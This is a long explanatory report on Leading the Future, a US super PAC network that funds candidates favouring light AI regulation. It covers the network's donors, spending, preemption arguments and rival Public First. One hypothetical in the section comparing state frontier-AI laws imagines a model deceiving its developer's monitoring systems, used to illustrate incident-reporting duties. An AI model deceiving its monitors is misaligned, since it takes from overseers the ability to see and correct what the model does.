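# How the founders and backers of Leading the Future justify their spending on US elections

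## What Leading the Future is, who runs it and who pays for it

Leading the Future is a US network of political committees that spends money to elect candidates who favour light regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and to defeat those who want more. It launched in August 2025, and its stated aim is a single set of federal AI rules in place of differing state laws. Its committees spent $37.6 million across 50 races over the 2026 election cycle, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's campaign-money tracker. Nearly all of the network's disclosed money came from four people: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna.

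Two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run the network and sign its statements. Backers such as Brockman and Andreessen do not necessarily share the reasons that Moffatt and Vlasto give for the spending.

### The legal forms and how the network uses them

Most of the network consists of super PACs. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as it neither gives money to their campaigns nor coordinates with them. Such spending is known as an independent expenditure. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). They grew out of *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision on election spending. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes corporations and very rich individuals as a major and growing source of election money since that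 decision. That paper is by Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants the legal framework behind super PACs overturned.

An independent expenditure need not focus on the spender's own issue. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, the network's Republican arm spent about $372,000 airing an ad that promoted Chris Gober, a candidate for Congress, as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad did not explicitly mention AI. The closest it came was a mention of Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

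The other legal form is the 501(c)(4), a non-profit named after a section of the tax code. It may campaign on issues and generally need not name its donors. According to NOTUS, a news outlet, such a non-profit can run an ad that comments on a candidate's record on AI and, if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", only has to report the total it raised in an annual tax return.

The main committee, also called Leading the Future, mostly takes in large gifts and passes money to Think Big, which spends it on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends it on Republican ones. As of June 2026 the main committee had made no independent expenditures of its own, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. It sent each of the other two $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)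 reports a further $10 million to each in the second quarter. The split lets the same few donors pay for "MAGA warrior" ads in one district and ads for Democrats in another. By Citation Needed's count, the network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats, and $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores.

A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, appeared in mid-October 2026 to support candidates friendly to data centres. It spent $2.5 million, all of it on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the network had also entered a state race by funding a committee backing the Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

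Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), runs issue ads. In October 2025 a person familiar with the plans told Axios that it would spend "eight figures", or at least $10 million, on ads by the following spring (*AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). The main committee's FEC filing for 2025, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists a single $500,000 payment to Build American AI (NOTUS reported $5 million, which does not match the filing). So most of the advertising budget had to come from later transfers or from donors whom the public cannot identify.

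Citation Needed argues that moving money through several committees hides where it started. This seems overstated for the super PACs, since a search for Think Big's donors leads to Leading the Future, and a second search leads to the Brockmans. The non-profit, however, does hide its donors. The network may also be hiding some of its spending. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks FEC disclosure rules.

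### The launch

The organisers announced the network on 25 August 2025. The supporters named in their press release, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway of SV Angel and Joe Lonsdale of 8VC, and the AI search company Perplexity. The organisers said that more than $100 million in initial funding was "already committed" and gave economic growth, national security and competition with China as reasons for the effort. They planned to begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and expand nationally during 2026.

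Moffatt comes from Republican politics. He was digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and founded the consulting firm Targeted Victory. According to the release, the firm has raised over $2 billion online for its clients and worked for every major Republican national committee. Vlasto worked for Democrats, as press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo. He is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

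The pairing is bipartisan, but Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found that several people around it came from Targeted Victory, Moffatt's old firm. Nathan Leamer, who runs the non-profit Build American AI, was a vice president there, and the non-profit's legal president was a managing director. Another former executive of the firm now lobbies on AI for Andreessen Horowitz.

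Leading the Future launched weeks after the Senate dropped a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The House had passed the moratorium, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's main budget law. It failed in the Senate because of opposition from both parties (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). A second attempt to limit state AI laws failed in Congress later in 2025.

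The industry therefore had the White House's support but not enough votes in Congress, and the states kept passing AI laws. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a law on large AI developers, in June 2025, and California already had several AI laws. An organisation that could change who sat in Congress and also work in state capitals would address both problems.

### Fairshake as the model

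Crypto companies and investors had already tried this approach in 2024. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on that year's elections, with Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending generously on allies and possible allies in both parties.

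Fairshake became known for its part in two races. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Democratic contest for the Senate, and in Ohio it worked against Sherrod Brown, a sitting senator and crypto sceptic. Both lost. It is hard to say how much Fairshake contributed to either result, and Quiroz-Gutierrez credits it only with "a role" in Brown's defeat. But the method can work even if the money wasn't decisive, as long as other politicians think it might have been and decide that a vote against the industry is not worth the risk. That deterrent effect was probably the main attraction for a group of donors who had just watched both parties reject the moratorium.

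The AI network also adopted some of the crypto campaign's smaller tools. Stand With Crypto, a group allied with that campaign, graded candidates on their support for the crypto industry. Build American AI has sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy, which Transformer interprets as preparation for grading them in the same way.

The comparison with crypto has a weakness, which Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the rival network Public First, pointed out in January 2026. He told NOTUS that AI is a general-purpose technology "that everyone has a view on", and that a campaign cannot count on a complacent public. Crypto regulation had been a niche subject, but voters were already arguing about data centres and jobs by the time Leading the Future began spending in earnest.

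### The money

Published totals for the network range from about $50 million to $140 million, mostly because they count different things. The "more than $100 million" figure from August 2025 was the amount supporters had promised. The main committee had received $25.1 million of it by launch day.

In January 2026 the organisers told reporters that the whole network, including its non-profits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in hand. In FEC filings published at the end of that month, the main committee reported only $50.3 million in receipts, including about $210,000 in bank interest. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives $50.8 million, which matches the main committee's receipts plus Conway's $500,000 gift to Think Big.

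That leaves roughly $74 million that the organisers counted but that does not appear in federal filings. Some of it may be held by Build American AI or state-level committees, and some was probably pledges. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that in April the organisers put the running total at more than $140 million. Their figure had grown by some $15 million in a quarter when the main committee alone took in $25 million. Unless they were rounding down heavily, part of the $125 million was money that donors had promised but not yet paid.

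The gifts in the federal records are few enough to list. The 2025 dates and sums come from the main committee's filing, except those for Conway and Lonsdale, which come from Citation Needed and NOTUS. Citation Needed also gives the date of the 2026 gifts.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 August 2025 | Marc Andreessen | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| 22 August 2025 | Ben Horowitz | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
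| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity | $100,000 | Leading the Future |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway | $500,000 | Think Big |
| By 31 December 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | American Mission |
| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
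| 11 February 2026 | Ben Horowitz | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |

The disclosed contributions total about $75.9 million, including $75 million from the Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman gifts. (Citation Needed's combined figure of $80.8 million appears to count the main committee's first $5 million transfer to Think Big twice.) Conway and Lonsdale, also named in the launch release, together gave less than one per cent of the total, and Perplexity gave even less.

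The filing shows that the $25 million of August 2025 came in a single payment from a16z Capital Management, the management company of Andreessen Horowitz. The committee then attributed half to each of the firm's founders, so it is fair to treat the money as the firm's as well as theirs. OpenAI does not appear among the donors. The Brockmans gave in their own names, though press accounts often conflate them with the company.

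The main committee received little new money after February. It held $51.1 million at the end of March, sent $20 million to its affiliates over the next three months, and still had $31.5 million at the end of June. A second $25 million the Brockmans had promised does not appear in these records. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each by November, and that the network finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

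### Public First

Leading the Future had no rival for about three months. In November 2025 Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, launched Public First to back candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Public First is structured much like Leading the Future. Its 501(c)(4), Public First Action, works with three super PACs: one bipartisan, one for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy PAC) and one for Republicans (Defending Our Values PAC).

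Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the group, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. It endorsed aims that included opposing preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. In announcing the second gift, Anthropic (2026) stated that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". It had not mentioned that limit in the February announcement.

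The restriction is narrower in effect than it may sound, because a large gift for education leaves other donors' money free for elections, and a 501(c)(4) need not disclose who those donors are. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent heavily in support of Bores. All of that could have come from donors other than Anthropic. The non-profit said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of this had come from Anthropic. Anthropic's staff can also give directly to the super PACs without any such condition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

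The size of Leading the Future's financial lead over Public First depends on the measure. At the end of June 2026, Leading the Future's main committee held about fifteen times as much cash as Public First's three super PACs combined. But by their own accounts, Leading the Future had raised $140 million by April and Public First had raised $80 million by June, a ratio of less than two to one.

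## The case for one national rule and for staying ahead of China

Leading the Future argues publicly that AI will bring growth and jobs, that differing state laws raise developers' costs and slow them down, and that delay in the United States helps China. It concludes that Congress should replace the state laws with a single national framework, and that voters should elect members who will vote for one.

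The organisers made their growth and China arguments in the launch statement, which Georgia CEO reprinted. They pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars a year going into AI infrastructure, and promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain superiority in AI. Their complaint about the states is clearest in a November 2025 statement on New York's RAISE Act, reproduced in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot*. Moffatt and Vlasto called the bill typical of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws", which they said would hold the country back and let China take the lead in AI. A week later Build American AI began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

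One good argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains a large model once and then offers it everywhere, so a state that regulates training or testing is in effect regulating for the other 49. The White House makes this point in its proposals, which call AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as Biometric Update reported. The number of laws also matters. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) counts well over 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and more than 100 new laws. Even if every law is sensible, each company has to read them all and work out which ones apply, and that is a greater burden for a company with five employees than for one with five thousand.

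The growth premise supports the argument less than its place at the start implies. A technology can be worth trillions of dollars and still be subject to a reporting duty, so the argument depends on how much growth a particular law would prevent. Moffatt and Vlasto give no estimate of that in either statement. Investors do seem to think that politics affects the industry's prospects. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares to the results of the November midterms. But share prices follow expected profits rather than jobs, and incident reports can't be the main reason for a fall that large. Some legislators expect job losses from AI. Connecticut now makes employers disclose whether mass layoffs are related to their use of AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

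### One developer under three state laws

The patchwork claim is easier to test, because three states have now passed laws on the same subject. California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. All three are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

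The table compares the main duties. It draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York statute, and guides for companies by the law firms Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and Cooley (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026) and the accounting firm KPMG (*State AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
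| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
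| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Suppose that at noon on Monday 6 March 2028 a large developer discovers that one of its models has been deceiving the company's monitoring systems, outside any test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois all count that as a critical safety incident. The developer must tell New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday, and California by 21 March. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

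One report can meet all of these deadlines. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the relevant section of the statute, lists four things a report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California's list is almost word for word the same. A developer that writes its report by Thursday can send copies to each state's agency and (in Illinois) the attorney general, and can correct it later in New York and California if the first account was wrong. The differing deadlines add some emails and perhaps an afternoon of a lawyer's work.

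The Illinois audit is a bigger burden. Every year the developer must hire an independent firm to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. It must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the findings. Neither of the other states requires this. Illinois also requires monthly updates to employees who raise concerns through the company's anonymous channel, and quarterly summaries to its directors. These burdens come from one strict law rather than from conflict between laws. None of the three laws requires anything that another forbids, so a developer can comply with all of them by meeting the strictest version of each duty and filing each state's separate forms.

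The cost in dollars is harder to estimate. Moffatt and Vlasto offered no figure, and the guides by Cooley, Davis Wright Tremaine and KPMG describe the duties but not their cost. No developer can yet have measured the cost of complying with all three laws, since only California's was in force in December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI, which would have to pay for the audits, endorsed the Illinois law, which may suggest that the company considers the cost bearable.

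Small companies are mostly exempt. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but in California, for example, it doesn't need a safety framework. A company that has never trained a model with the threshold amount of computing power has no duties as a developer. The California definition covers a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a start-up that adapts someone else's model appears to fall outside it. KPMG thinks only a few companies currently meet the thresholds, though it expects the number could rise rapidly by 2030. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for start-ups, complains in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that even the amended RAISE Act adds to a patchwork "for small developers to navigate", but that is hard to accept given these exemptions.

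Davis Wright Tremaine says the three laws together already amount to a de facto national standard, and according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), this outcome is more likely than a patchwork of 50 different state regimes. I would not go quite that far, because the laws could easily diverge again. Illinois added its audit only months after New York moved towards California's text, and in May 2026 the New York senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill, listed in Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), that would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks.

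The patchwork argument is also stronger outside frontier safety. States have passed laws on chatbots, AI in hiring and AI-generated performers in advertisements, and these can reach companies of any size. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many such laws put duties on both the company that builds a system and the one that uses it. Moffatt and Vlasto could have built a better case on those laws than on the bill they chose as their clear example, which is about a handful of very large developers.

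### Whether state laws help China

The group's statements link a single national rule to staying ahead of China without explaining the connection. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt did the same in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, warning of groups that "want to open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence". An essay in Tech Policy Press supporting the White House's plan likewise predicts that different rules in each state would give China an advantage.

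A disclosure law would help China only if it delayed American models, diverted a meaningful share of developers' effort, or revealed something useful to a rival. Delay looks unlikely under the current laws. California lets a developer publish its transparency report when it releases a model, and accepts the model card that developers commonly publish anyway. No state official has to approve the model first. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) comes closest to such a requirement, but a large developer only has to file its disclosure statement and pay its share of costs before operating a frontier model in the state.

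Compliance also diverts little effort at a company with more than half a billion dollars in revenue, even with an annual audit. As for leaks, California lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger national security or their own cybersecurity, and New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. Moffatt and Vlasto also claimed that bills like the RAISE Act would leave users exposed to "foreign influence and manipulation", but it is difficult to see how a duty to publish safety protocols could do that.

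However, if Chinese developers are only months behind, a law that let officials hold back a finished model could use up much of the American lead in one long hold. The proposal that comes closest to this is federal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give Washington that power in a bill that would also override state laws. A single national rule could therefore still delay American models.

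China announced in November 2026 that it would speed up its own AI legislation. This weakens the broad version of the argument, that any American rule helps a rival that has none. It weakens the narrow version much less, because China can legislate for the whole country at once, as Leading the Future says it wants Congress to do. The announcement also does not show that China's rules will be as demanding as New York's.

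### The RAISE Act before and after its amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than three months before California enacted SB 53. According to Kiowa County Press, the legislature's version required large developers to adopt a safety policy against critical harm before deploying a frontier model. It also required them to publish safety protocols and disclose serious incidents, and allowed the state attorney general to seek civil penalties if they did not. Moffatt and Vlasto attacked this bill in November, while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign it.

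Industry lobbyists pressed for changes to the bill, arguing that state bills should be uniform, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul agreed to much of this. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she first proposed replacing the whole text with the exact wording of California's weaker law, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. Hochul signed the bill on those terms in December 2025. The legislature passed the agreed amendments separately, and they became law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

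The changes weakened the reporting requirements and reduced the penalties, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The final law is still stricter than California's in several ways, including its 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

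Leading the Future came to support the final law. In July 2026, Vlasto pointed to that support when he denied to CNBC that the group opposed state laws. He said it wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework".

On a charitable reading, the group has been consistent. It objected to a New York law that differed from California's and dropped the objection once the two were close. It also accepted a law stricter than California's, which a group that only wanted the weakest possible rules might not have done.

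The other reading is that the group wanted weaker rules and got them. Hochul's changes made the law both more uniform and more lenient, so the group's support for the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. In the November statement, though, Moffatt and Vlasto complained that the bill was uninformed and bureaucratic, and accused its sponsor, Alex Bores, of pushing legislation that would "handcuff" the country. Those are objections to what the bill required, and they would apply equally if every state had passed the same text. CNBC also reports that the group kept opposing Bores after the weaker version became law, largely because he had pushed for the stronger one. I think this second reading explains more of the record, although the group could also have sincerely wanted uniform rules. Its response to a bill that was both uniform and strict would be a better test.

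### Preemption and what would replace the state laws

Critics of preemption mainly fear that Congress will remove the states' rules and put nothing in their place. The 2025 moratorium would have come close to doing this, but the Senate voted 99–1 to strip it out. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, told CNBC that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". Lieu added that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal privacy standard that served as a floor. A floor lets states set stricter rules, which full preemption would prevent.

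Brad Carson of Public First takes a similar position. His group has fought efforts to override state laws, but he told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive approach. So the two networks disagree more about what Congress has to enact before federal law displaces state law than about whether it may ever do so.

Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, puts preemption first. He told CNBC that state laws are "hurting innovation" and that overriding them will be "the foundation of anything we do". The best argument for this order is that Congress is slow. If preemption has to wait for a complete federal law, the states may have passed several hundred more AI laws by then, and companies will have spent years adapting to rules that Congress later overrides. The drawback is that nobody would be enforcing frontier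 safety rules between preemption and the complete law, while the models are changing quickly.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave states free to enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Frontier risks are not a major focus of the recommendations, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*.

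Congress has since produced proposals that better address the critics' objections. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. In exchange, it would impose much of what the three states already require, with incident reports due within 15 days, as in California, and independent audits every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. But a safety group cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

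The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft's preemption clause to have the most effect on the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, which already resemble one another. State laws on how companies offer and use AI products would mostly survive, leaving in place the part of the patchwork that is more likely to trouble ordinary businesses. A large developer would follow one set of rules instead of three similar ones, but it would also pay for more audits.

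It is unclear whether Leading the Future would regard this as the framework it has been asking for. At launch the organisers promised "a clear, high-level policy agenda". In November 2025 they wanted a framework that strengthens the economy, creates jobs, supports communities and protects users. Their April 2026 statement to Axios mentioned jobs again and added the safety of families. Almost any member of Congress could endorse these aims. The organisers did not address incident reports, audits or fines in any of the three statements, or how far a federal law should limit the states. CNBC found that both networks accept some guardrails, including protections for children online. Beyond that, the most specific evidence is Leading the Future's support for the amended RAISE Act, which suggests that it would tolerate published safety frameworks, a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to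 $3 million.

No national framework had become law by early December 2026. Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, a successor to the June draft, on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set uniform standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork. The Senate negotiators' draft went further, with a legal duty of care for AI companies and the power to block unsafe models.

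Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith expects the patchwork to outlast the midterms but thinks a federal standard is now possible. It would need the votes of Democrats who share Lieu's objection and the signature of a president who wants a light standard. If it passes, it will probably require more of large developers than the moratorium's supporters had in mind in 2025.

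## What each backer has said in his or her own name

Moffatt and Vlasto, speaking for the network, argue for a national framework, but the backers have mostly given other reasons. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz published theirs well before Leading the Future existed. Greg Brockman explained his gift in a post at the end of 2025, more than three months after making it, and by June 2026 he was telling colleagues he had no plans to give more.

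### Andreessen Horowitz

The firm announced its move into electoral politics on its website on 14 December 2023. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) described himself and his colleagues as "non-partisan, one issue voters". He said they would back any candidate who supported an optimistic future built on technology, and oppose any who wanted to "choke off important technologies". He accepted that good regulation can help an industry, and gave the internet rules of the 1990s as an example. He used the example of nuclear power to argue that politicised rules can kill an industry and make climate change worse.

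Horowitz wrote that the law should make AI behave within society's existing rules "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that developers count to measure how much computing went into training a model. California, New York and Illinois later used such a count to define which models their frontier AI laws cover, so Horowitz's objection applies to those definitions.

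His approach is attractive because it punishes harm whoever causes it and leaves research alone. A start-up would never need a lawyer to train a model. The approach works much less well for the large-scale harms that the frontier laws address, because a court that steps in after 50 deaths is too late to prevent them. The case for Horowitz's rule therefore depends largely on how likely such disasters are, which he did not discuss in the post.

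Tech Policy Press' *Parsing the political project of techno optimism* credits Horowitz with "saying the quiet part out loud" but questions what was new, given Andreessen's long history of political donations. Horowitz did at least commit the firm to a rule that outsiders could check. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that he applied it to the presidential election in July 2024, preferring Donald Trump on technology while admitting that he was no expert on other areas of government.

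Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) made the argument more fully in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for start-ups. They said the firm would support politicians who supported Little Tech, oppose those who opposed it, and work in good faith with those in the middle who had concerns.

Their central claim is about regulatory capture, in which an industry's dominant companies shape the rules that should constrain them. They argue that new companies drive technological progress, but that the few that become dominant use their influence in Washington to build "a wall of laws and regulations" that newcomers cannot climb. Competition then weakens and productivity growth slows, they say, and the country loses some of its economic and military strength as a result.

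A fixed cost can be a barrier to small companies. Suppose a rule costs every company $2 million a year to follow. A start-up with $3 million in revenue would probably close. A company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice the cost, and might even welcome the rule because it could gain from having fewer competitors.

Some events in 2026 fit this theory. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and Anthropic funded Public First Action, as Andreessen and Horowitz would expect large companies to do. But the three frontier laws exempt small companies from most of their duties, which an incumbent that wanted to keep start-ups out would be unlikely to support. The firm's choice of allies is also hard to reconcile with the theory, since the network's other main donors were the president of OpenAI and his wife.

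The usual reply to the firm is that it has money at stake. The Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025) reports that it has billions of dollars invested in AI and cryptocurrency, and had spent $2.7 million lobbying Congress in 2025 as of August. The capture argument could still be right, and the incumbents it criticises also have money at stake, but the firm's word is weak evidence on whether a given rule hurts the public or only investors. The 2024 essay doesn't separate the two kinds of harm. Andreessen and Horowitz list a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains among the dangers to start-ups, and say it would also kill the venture capital industry, which is their own business.

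Neither essay mentions Leading the Future, which did not yet exist. When the network launched on 25 August 2025, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, described it as a milestone in the firm's long-term strategy of supporting lawmakers who favour technology. CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy* quotes the most of his statement, which Quiroz-Gutierrez traces to a post on X. McCune wrote that AI could drive the next wave of American growth, create jobs and raise productivity in every sector. He added that "this is also a race with China", and that without the right policies the United States risked giving up the future of AI, its economic strength and its national security.

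This is close to what the organisers said on the same day. Like them, McCune did not say which policies are the right ones. He also left out the argument about incumbents, at least in the words that CryptoSlate and Quiroz-Gutierrez quote. The founders' essays make a better case for the spending than the statement that accompanied it.

In his best-known remark on the subject, Andreessen used the phrase "doomer astroturf" to describe the efforts of people who fear for human survival and ask Congress for more AI regulation. Astroturf is an organised campaign made to look like a spontaneous public movement. The Washington Post reported the remark two days after the launch, without giving its date or occasion.

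There is organised money on that side, including Public First's $80 million. But the remark is about who is campaigning, and a well-funded campaign can still be right. The remark also doesn't explain wider public opinion. In a Pew poll from September 2025, 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, though the question was about risks in general and not about human survival. Few of those people can be part of an organised campaign.

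### Greg and Anna Brockman

On 31 December 2025 Greg Brockman wrote on X that he and his wife, Anna, had begun making political contributions that year. He said the gifts reflected support for "policies that advance American innovation" and for constructive dialogue with government. He wrote for both of them, and news coverage of the gifts has relied on his words rather than hers.

*OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*, an article from January 2026, contrasts that post with one Brockman co-wrote in 2019. In the earlier post he stressed how hard it is to change powerful systems after deployment, and said it was important to "address AGI's safety and policy risks before it is created". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The two posts do not strictly conflict, since someone can want both growth and early precautions. But the 2019 post is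 a good answer to Horowitz's view that the law should deal with what AI does and leave its development alone, and in 2025 Brockman was funding the same network as Horowitz.

In 2025 the Brockmans also gave $25 million, the same amount they gave Leading the Future, to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Brockman's December post covered both gifts, which may be why the reason he offered was so general.

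In a February 2026 interview with Wired, Brockman called AI the most impactful thing humanity has ever created and said that "making that benefit everyone" mattered most, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. He also said he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI.

The appeal to everyone's benefit does little to explain this particular gift, since a donor to Public First could say the same thing in good faith. The point about public opinion explains more, because it accounts for the timing and for the choice of a group that promotes AI. But it leaves the purpose of the gift unclear. A donor who sees the public turning against AI might pay to change people's minds or to elect politicians who will resist public opinion.

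Brockman was clearer about regulation in July 2026, after he had stopped giving. In *What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup*, Shontell (2026) asked him about a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI oversight body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Brockman called the idea "quite good" and said that a vacuum "slows everyone down", because companies don't know how to proceed or whom to talk to. This argument for having rules fits Leading the Future's call for a national framework, but it would also fit a much stricter framework than the group has suggested.

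### How the second $25 million fell through

Leading the Future had said that the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February 2026 it told The New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. The second half had not arrived by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the committee reported no new donations from anyone in the third quarter.

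Brockman gave the first public sign of distance from the group in a May interview, when he said he did not agree with all of its spending decisions. Stan, who cites The Wall Street Journal for this, does not say which decisions Brockman meant.

On 28 May the network's non-profit, Build American AI, said it supported overall an Illinois bill that would require outside audits of frontier models, but warned that the audits could become "politicized or ineffective" if officials without enough expertise ran them. The same day, Brockman denied that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future and said the money came from him and his wife personally, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

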